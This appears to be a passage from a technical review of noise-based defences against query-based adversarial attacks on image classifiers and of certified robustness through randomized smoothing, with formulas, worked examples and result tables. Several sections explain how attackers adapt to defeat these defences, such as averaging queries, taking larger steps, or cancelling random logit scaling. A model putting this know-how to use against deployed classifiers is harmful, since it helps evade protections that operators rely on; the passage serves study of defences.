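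Suppose $f$ has a slope of 0.5 along $u$ and the step is 0.01, so the two answers differ by 0.005. If the defence adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each answer, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{2} \approx 0.028$, more than five times the true difference. The measured difference then has the wrong sign 43% of the time. To reduce this standard deviation to half the true difference, the attacker must average 128 repetitions, or 256 queries, for this one direction. Ordinary users would hardly notice the noise, since a lead of 0.2 is ten times the standard deviation of the noise in a single answer.

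The attacker does not need to know each slope accurately, because averaging over many directions also averages out the noise. If $f$ is locally linear with a gradient of length $G$, and each difference has an error of $e$, then $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions give an estimate whose squared cosine with the true gradient is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{d}{n}\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{\mu^2 G^2}\right)}.$$

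The noise therefore multiplies the number of directions the attacker needs by $1 + e^2/(\mu G)^2$, which is 33 in the example if $G = 0.5$. In this model, querying new directions is always at least as good as repeating old ones.

### Noise on the input

The same formula applies to noise added to the image. Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ on the pixels changes $f$ by about $\sigma G$, so $e = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma G$ and the number of queries rises by a factor of $1 + 2\sigma^2/\mu^2$. The network's steepness $G$ cancels out, so this factor depends only on the ratio of the defender's noise $\sigma$ to the attacker's step $\mu$.

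Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that small input noise could neutralise most query attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argued in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that such results overestimate the protection from small noise, because an attacker can take larger steps. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows as $(\sigma/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2)^2$. When $\sigma/\mu$ is large, this bound grows at the same rate as the factor above.

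Their defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to each submitted image and runs the network once. They also tested a version that first fine-tunes the network on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed on a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 queries per image and a limit of 0.05 (12.75/255) on the change to each pixel value. The attacker did not have the weights but adapted to the noise by tuning the step size and the number of repeated queries. SignHunter is a random-search attack that flips the signs of parts of the change.

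| Network | Clean accuracy | NES | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.60% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 93.60% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned on noise, none at prediction | 91.72% | 40.7% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| Fine-tuned, input noise of 0.05 | 92.40% | 51.6% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| RSE | 84.12% | 39.6% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 80.7% | 47.6% | 49.9% |
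| PNI | 87.20% | 72.5% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| Adversarial training, input noise of 0.05 | 87.40% | 84.2% | 73.7% | 73.0% |

Adding noise of 0.02 without retraining the network stopped few attacks once the attacker adapted. RSE did no better than the fine-tuned network with input noise under any of the three attacks, and its clean accuracy was eight points lower. Adding noise to the adversarially trained network raised SignHunter's failure rate by 26 points and Square's by 23 points, and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

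Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful once the lead falls below zero, which can happen by chance when the answers are noisy, so these figures are not robust accuracies.

### Noise in the hidden features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add Gaussian noise to the outputs of chosen inner layers, without retraining. The error in the attacker's difference is then $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\|\nabla_h f\|_2$, where $\nabla_h f$ is the gradient with respect to the noisy layer. For a random Gaussian direction in the linear model, the difference has the wrong sign with probability

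$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_h f\|_2}{\mu\,\|\nabla_x f\|_2}\right),$$

and their theorem has the same form. Now the steepness does not cancel, so the choice of layer matters. They argue that deeper layers often allow more disruption for the same loss of clean accuracy.

To compare the two kinds of noise fairly, the paper sets each to a strength that lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with clean accuracy lowered by about two points or less, VGG19 kept 58.4% accuracy after 10,000 queries from the Square attack with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise. The gap was much smaller for other networks, such as ResNet-50, which kept 52.8% with feature noise and 48.8% with input noise. On ImageNet, a DeiT transformer kept 69.1% with feature noise and 67.2% with input noise. The attacks in these tests were standard ones not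 adapted to the noise, though other experiments in the paper used adapted attacks.

### Repeating queries and taking larger steps

An attacker who knows about the noise can submit each image several times and average the outputs, a form of EOT that needs no gradients. This leaves fewer steps for the attack if the number of queries is fixed. But when Nguyen and colleagues averaged ten outputs per image within the same 10,000 queries, VGG19's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 23.1% with feature noise and from 27.1% to 3.2% with input noise.

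Qin and colleagues also found that averaging ten answers helped Square at a fixed budget, lowering its failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. It did not help NES on ImageNet, where failures rose from 76.2% to 78.1%. This fits the linear model, in which sampling new directions improves a gradient estimate more than repeating old ones. Random search, which Square uses, accepts or rejects each change separately, so accurate comparisons help it more.

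Averaging helped the attacker less in a later test. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran the Square attack against a ResNet-18 with feature noise. With 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 70.9% of images without averaging and 71.6% with ten answers averaged, though the two tests used different samples of images. Averaging looks more effective in the paper's adaptive test because the version without averaging stopped after 1,000 queries.

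Random search can also get stuck when noise makes a reading too low. Suppose the attack stores the lowest lead it has seen. With noise of 0.02, the largest downward error in 100 readings is about 0.05, ten times the signal in the worked example, so few later changes will give a reading below the stored one. Querying the current image again at each step fixes this and adds one query per step.

An attacker can often use fewer queries by taking larger steps than by averaging. Against input noise of 0.02, averaging multiplies the number of queries by 801 for a step of 0.001 but by only 9 for a step of 0.01. Qin and colleagues found that NES failed on 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images with the smaller step, while the tuned version in the table failed on 5.0%. But a larger step gives a poorer estimate of the local slope when the scores curve. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's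 failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

An attacker can remove some kinds of randomness without using either reply. Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying all the raw scores by one random factor, between 0.5 and 10 in one version. An attacker who knows this can cancel the factor in a single query by dividing one gap between raw scores by another. The researchers' adaptive attack averaged the answers instead, so their results probably overstate the protection.

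### Gradient confusion

Averaging removes random errors, but it cannot remove an error that is the same every time. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use this idea in a defence with no randomness. For each image, it computes how the lead depends on the pixels, then looks for altered class probabilities $\tilde y$ that would point an attacker in a different direction:

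$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \langle \nabla_x f,\, \nabla_x \tilde f\,\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le 0.5.$$

Here $\hat y$ denotes the true probabilities and $\tilde f$ is the lead computed from the altered probabilities. The program solves an approximate version of this problem and restores the original winning class if it has changed.

The main tests allowed 1,000 queries per image and used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the Square attack succeeded on 99.4% of images with no defence, 80.5% with input noise of 0.01, 64.1% with noise on the raw scores, and 30.7% with gradient confusion.

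The adaptive tests by Javeri and colleagues are weaker than they look. They tried averaging ten answers, and they tried Pendulum, which reverses direction when progress stalls. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, these attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images. The paper gives 30.1% as the worst case, although the standard Square attack had already succeeded on 33.8%. Averaging only wastes queries because the ten answers are identical, and Pendulum was designed to defeat a different defence.

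It is also unclear why gradient confusion works as well as it does. Over 100 steps of Square on ten CIFAR-10 images, the altered direction differed from the original by about 25° to 28° on average. In the paper's analysis, an angle of this size makes random search misjudge only about 15% of very small steps. The slope along a direction 27° off the true gradient is still 89% of the slope along the gradient itself. An attack designed for this defence might therefore do much better.

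### Attacks that avoid the scores

A label-only attack uses only the model's predicted class. Gradient confusion and random scaling leave that class unchanged, so they don't protect against these attacks. Input and feature noise can change the predicted class for inputs near the decision boundary. Nguyen and colleagues found that input noise raised VGG19's accuracy under SignFlip, a label-only attack, from 6.4% to 86.0%, and feature noise raised it to 76.5%.

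SignFlip was not designed for noisy answers, however. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) showed how much this matters by adapting an existing attack, HopSkipJump, to handle noise. HopSkipJump finds a point on the boundary by binary search, uses labels at nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, and moves along it towards the original image. One wrong label can ruin the binary search. When 5% of labels on MNIST were wrong, the median distance of HopSkipJump's adversarial images from the originals rose from 0.006 to 0.022, in scaled Euclidean units.

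PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with one that also estimates the noise, then calculates how many labels it needs. Its distance stayed at 0.006. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, the number needed to estimate the boundary's direction grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. This factor is 1.2 when 5% of labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks defended with dropout, Gaussian input noise, or random cropping and resizing. Their attack found adversarial images about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without randomness, and they concluded that the defences add almost no robustness. The attack worked without information about which kind of noise the network used, but at high noise levels it could need a million queries.

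A transfer attack does not probe the target, so it does not rely on the small differences that the noise hides. It does need a substitute network that resembles the target, and Qin and colleagues argue that the data needed to train one are hard to obtain. Neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer attacks.

### What the defender pays

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the network. Dashtbani and colleagues found that input noise of 0.02 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.5 points for a VGG-16 but by 3.4 points for a ResNet-18. The product $\sigma\|\nabla_h f\|_2$, which disrupts the attacker's comparisons, also causes mistakes on clean images where the correct class has only a small lead.

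Averaging over draws, as RSE does, recovers some accuracy but also removes some of the noise that the attacker would otherwise have to average out. With 50 draws per answer, the variance of the noise falls by a factor of 50, and so does the number of extra queries the attacker needs, $2\sigma^2/\mu^2$.

Gradient confusion does not change clean accuracy, but it distorts the class probabilities, which matters to users who rely on the network's confidence. On ImageNet, their absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.11 for input noise. Gradient confusion also makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

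### Query cost is not white-box robustness

In the worked example, the attacker needed 256 queries to estimate one slope because of the noise. A white-box attacker would get the exact slope from a single backward pass, because adding noise to an output does not change its derivative. Noise on the input or in the features changes the gradient, but a white-box attacker still doesn't have to estimate it by subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

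The noise makes adversarial images harder to find but does not remove them. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their analysis that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's output. Under that assumption, any image that fools the original network also fools the noisy one on average.

A claim that noise forces an attacker to make more queries should therefore state the query budget. In the tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, the Square attack succeeded against input noise of 0.01 on 56.8% of images with 1,000 queries and on 89.8% of a different sample with 10,000. Requiring more queries helps if the provider charges for them, limits them or watches for many similar images. It helps less if one adversarial image can be reused against every copy of the model, since the attacker then has to search only once.

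## Proving a safe radius with fixed Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound. It classifies many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of fixed strength added, and takes a vote. It then uses the winning class's share of the votes to prove that no change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the answer, whatever attack produces the change.

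### A first guarantee, borrowed from privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, proved the first guarantee of this kind. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. For any two images $x$ and $x'$ within a distance $L$ of each other, and any set $S$ of outputs, the noisy network $A$ has to satisfy

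$$\Pr[A(x) \in S] \le e^{\kappa} \Pr[A(x') \in S] + \tau.$$

Small values of $\kappa$ and $\tau$ mean that the two images give nearly the same distribution of outputs. The average score of each class then cannot move far either, so a class with a large enough lead at $x$ also wins at $x'$. The condition for class $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\kappa} \max_{c \ne k} \mathbb{E}[A_c(x)] + (1 + e^{\kappa})\,\tau.$$

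Gaussian noise on the pixels meets the privacy requirement if $\sigma = L\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\tau)}/\kappa$, with $\kappa$ at most 1. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and two classes have average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice of $\kappa$ and $\tau$ gives a provable radius of about 0.20.

Lecuyer and colleagues certified 60% accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10.

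### The tight radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. They start from any base classifier $f$ and define the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x + r) = c\big], \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Their theorem is that $g(x+\delta)$ is still the top class for every change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

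$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

In practice they set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$, more than three times what the privacy argument gives.

A Euclidean radius of 0.64 is small when the attacker may change every pixel. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, it allows each value to change by only $0.64/\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 3/255. Allowing every value to change by 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and the top class would need a probability of about 0.9997 to reach that radius at $\sigma = 0.5$.

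Larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's height and width can double the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, also doubles, so the guaranteed change per pixel value stays the same.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof assumes only the base classifier's class probabilities under noise centred on $x$. It therefore has to hold for every classifier that returns the top class with probability $p$ under that noise, including the one whose probability of returning that class falls the most when an attacker moves the centre to $x+\delta$.

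Such a classifier has to give a wrong answer on noisy images with total probability $1-p$ before the attack. To do the most damage, it should choose those that become much more likely after the shift. For a noisy image $z$, the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{\text{density around } x+\delta}{\text{density around } x} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

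This depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier is therefore wrong on a half-space, the set of all points beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. In statistics, this argument is known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for telling two distributions apart.

Before the attack, this boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$. Moving the centre towards it by $\|\delta\|_2$ leaves the top class with probability

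$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. A neural network, however, can be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, even though the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

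### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on the class's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise, abstain.

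The second batch has to be new because reusing the first would give too high an estimate for a class that did well in it by chance. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.63. If there are only 100 copies and 90 agree, the radius drops to about 0.38.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is only $0.001^{1/n}$, so the largest radius that the procedure can return is

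$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big).$$

With 100,000 samples this is about $3.8\,\sigma$. Ten times as many samples raise it only to about $4.35\,\sigma$. (Cohen and colleagues write that 100,000 samples are enough for $4\,\sigma$, but their formula requires about 218,000.)

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a class without a radius takes less computation. The prediction procedure counts votes over, for example, 100 noisy copies of the image and abstains unless the top class is clearly ahead. If only two classes get votes, the top class needs at least 67 of the 100. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

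The certificate applies to the ideal classifier $g$, which uses unlimited samples. An attacker may still be able to change the image within the certified radius so that the top class barely leads, which would make the prediction procedure abstain most of the time. Each prediction also has up to a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong class, so over 1,000 attempts on the same image, the chance of at least one wrong answer could reach 63%.

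Rounding errors can also make a certificate false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) gives a simple classifier for which this happens in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### Why the noise level has to stay constant

In the proof, the noise distribution at the attacked image is a shifted copy of the one at the original image. If $\sigma$ depended on the image, the attacked image might get noise of a different strength, and the worst-case classifier's output could depend on that difference.

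In high dimensions, even a small difference in noise strength is easy to detect. For a small colour image, the squared length of the noise averages $3{,}072\,\sigma^2$, with a standard deviation of 2.6% of that average. If the attack changes $\sigma$ by 5%, the average squared length changes by about 10%, or four standard deviations. A base classifier could then be right on nearly all noisy copies of the original image and wrong on nearly all noisy copies of the attacked one.

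PNI's input noise has this problem because its strength depends on the spread of the pixel values. Lecuyer and colleagues had to remove a step that standardised each image because it introduced a similar variation. Training could set $\sigma$ without affecting the proof, provided every image then gets the same value.

There is still a good reason to vary $\sigma$. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), images near the decision boundary may tolerate only a little noise before they are misclassified, while images far from it can tolerate more and so get a larger certified radius. One approach limits how quickly $\sigma$ may change between neighbouring images. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) attributes the resulting loss of certified radius to the number of dimensions, and finds that the loss is smaller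 when $\sigma$ is small.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) avoids a varying $\sigma$ by trying several smoothed classifiers in turn, each with its own fixed noise level, and moving to the next when one abstains. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) instead prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that $\sigma$ only has to be constant near each image. Some earlier methods kept $\sigma$ locally constant by storing a region around each test image and reusing that image's $\sigma$ there, but their answers depend on which images came before.

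Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network, with its own fixed noise, to choose $\sigma$ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Smoothing certifies this choice like any other prediction. If the choice cannot change within a radius $R_\sigma$, every image within that radius gets the same $\sigma$, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies there. The final radius is

$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c),$$

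where $R_c$ is the usual radius for the class. Either certificate could be wrong, so each gets half of the permitted 0.1% failure probability. With 10,000 samples, certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

### What carries over to RSE

Liu and colleagues did not compute a certificate for RSE, and Cohen and colleagues list it among earlier techniques that resemble smoothing but have no guarantee. However, RSE adds Gaussian noise of constant strength to the pixels, and the rest of the network receives only the noisy image, as the theorem requires.

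RSE also adds noise in its inner layers, so its base classifier can give different answers to the same noisy image. Cohen and colleagues' theorem still applies, because it covers "any deterministic or random function". Their proof depends only on the probability that the base classifier returns each class on a given noisy image. In RSE, that probability is an average over the inner noise, and $p_A$ also averages over the pixel noise.

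The confidence bound requires independent passes. RSE meets this condition if every pass draws fresh noise in every layer. A Bayesian network that reuses one draw of its weights for a whole batch violates it, because an unusual draw would affect many votes at once.

The theorem counts votes, whereas RSE averages class probabilities. To connect the two, suppose each pass picks its class at random, according to the probabilities the network gives. The chance that it picks class $c$ is then exactly the averaged probability of $c$, and the theorem already covers such a random classifier. With unlimited draws, RSE's averaged prediction therefore has a certified radius of

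$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar q_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar q_B)\Big),$$

where $\bar q_A$ and $\bar q_B$ are the two highest averaged probabilities and $\sigma$ is the noise on the pixels. Cohen and colleagues also cite a more general result, published after they first released their paper, that gives the same radius for any averaged score between 0 and 1.

Averaging can certify a much smaller radius than voting. If every pass gives the top class a probability of 0.6 and a single rival 0.4, the true vote share is 100%, but the averaged probability supports a radius of only $0.25\,\sigma$. A finite number of samples can also limit the radius more under averaging. Lecuyer and colleagues bound averaged scores with Hoeffding's inequality, among other methods. With 100,000 samples, a one-sided version of that bound limits the radius to about $2.5\,\sigma$, even if every score is 1. Drawing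 one class from the predicted probabilities on each pass restores the $3.8\,\sigma$ limit.

With RSE's pixel noise of 0.2, a top-class probability of 0.9 would give a radius of 0.26, or about 1.2/255 per pixel value. If all 50 draws of a normal RSE prediction agreed, the certified radius under voting would be 0.23. With 100,000 agreeing draws, it would be 0.76. Covering 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, which would take more than $10^{18}$ draws to certify. Smoothing therefore cannot explain any robustness that RSE has at 8/255, though it could prove some at small Euclidean distances. Cohen and colleagues certified about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, with both $\sigma = 0.12$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. RSE might do worse, since its inner noise makes single passes less reliable.

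Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, also smooth models whose own outputs are random. These models predict quantities such as the path of another car, which might turn now or wait. Ordinary smoothing would average the two paths into one that no driver would take. Their method groups the noisy predictions into clusters, discards outliers, averages within each cluster and then picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely to be picked.

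Their theorem defines its probabilities jointly over the input noise and the model's own randomness, and reduces them by the same formula as Cohen and colleagues' proof. This supports treating RSE's inner noise the same way, although the theorem adds no new certificate for classifiers. It also bounds the method's output after a finite number of draws.

The same idea works for a classifier that votes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a true top-class probability of 0.9, a single pass is still right at least $\Phi(1.28 - 0.6) = 75\%$ of the time after any input change of length up to 0.3. A vote of 11 passes is then right at least 96% of the time. A designer could use this calculation to state how often a prediction from a finite number of passes stays right under such a change.

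### Certificates from noise inside the network

RSE's inner noise affects $p_A$ but adds nothing else to the radius. Noise inside a network can support a certificate of its own if the designer limits how much the earlier layers stretch a change to the image. Lecuyer and colleagues call the largest possible stretch the sensitivity, $\Delta$. If a change has length $\|\delta\|_2$ in the image, it has length at most $\Delta\|\delta\|_2$ where the noise enters. Combining this with Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a radius of

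$$\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Training tends to increase $\Delta$ because larger activations make the noise relatively weaker. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by rescaling or projecting the weights of the earlier layers during training. RSE has no such limit, so activations in its inner layers can grow in this way. With inner noise of 0.1, the first convolution would need a sensitivity below 0.5 for this formula to give a larger radius than the one for RSE's pixel noise at the same $p_A$.

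If the noise is added at a deeper layer, the designer has to multiply the sensitivities of all the layers before it, which makes the bound very loose. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early. No shortcut connection may carry noise-free values past the noise layer, because the attacker's change could then reach the output without added noise. For ImageNet, they put the noise in a small separate network in front of the classifier, so they didn't have to train the large classifier from scratch.

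Dhar and colleagues derive a certificate for a network with inner noise by limiting how much the network can magnify a change in its input, without using the distribution of the noise. They average the raw class scores over the noise and divide the gap between the top two by 4 to get the certified radius. This is valid only if the whole network, not just each layer, magnifies changes by at most a factor of 2. Ten layers that each reach this limit could together magnify a change by a factor of 1,024, in which case a gap of 4 would certify a radius of 0.002 instead of 1.

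Their results have a related problem. With $\sigma = 0.25$, they report 36.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 and 8.5% at 2.0. Both radii exceed 0.95, the largest that a vote over 100,000 samples can certify at this noise level. They would have to come from the stretching argument or from vastly more samples, so these figures are not good evidence of what inner noise can certify.

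### Recent certified accuracies

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. At a radius of zero, it equals clean accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 0.25$ had a clean accuracy of 77% and a certified accuracy of 42% at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1.0$, these fell to 47% and 34%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 rose from zero to 14%. On ImageNet, their best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0, and the networks that achieved these results had clean accuracies of 67% and 57%.

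More recent systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model and then classify the result. Sun and colleagues tested this with fixed noise levels and with two methods that vary them, using 10,000 samples per image at 99.9% confidence. This gives a limit of about $3.2\,\sigma$. For CIFAR-10 they report:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
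| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Multi-scale: 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 7.91% |
| Dual smoothing: 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

On ImageNet the results were:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
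|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multi-scale: 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing: 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Raising fixed noise from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 39 points. Fixed noise of 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than dual smoothing, which varies the noise, at every radius in the table up to 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1.5 on ImageNet. It also gives slightly higher clean accuracy on both datasets, even though the fixed-noise systems were not fine-tuned and both methods with varying noise were. Sun and colleagues argue that dual smoothing performs well at both small and large radii, which no single noise level can do, but varying $\sigma$ helps only at larger radii, where noise of 0.5 cannot certify any input with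 10,000 samples.

The last column for CIFAR-10 is close to 1.74, the radius that covers every change of up to 8/255. These systems can prove robustness to all such changes for less than 9% of test images. Adversarially trained networks often keep 40% to 50% accuracy under strong attacks at that limit, but without a proof.
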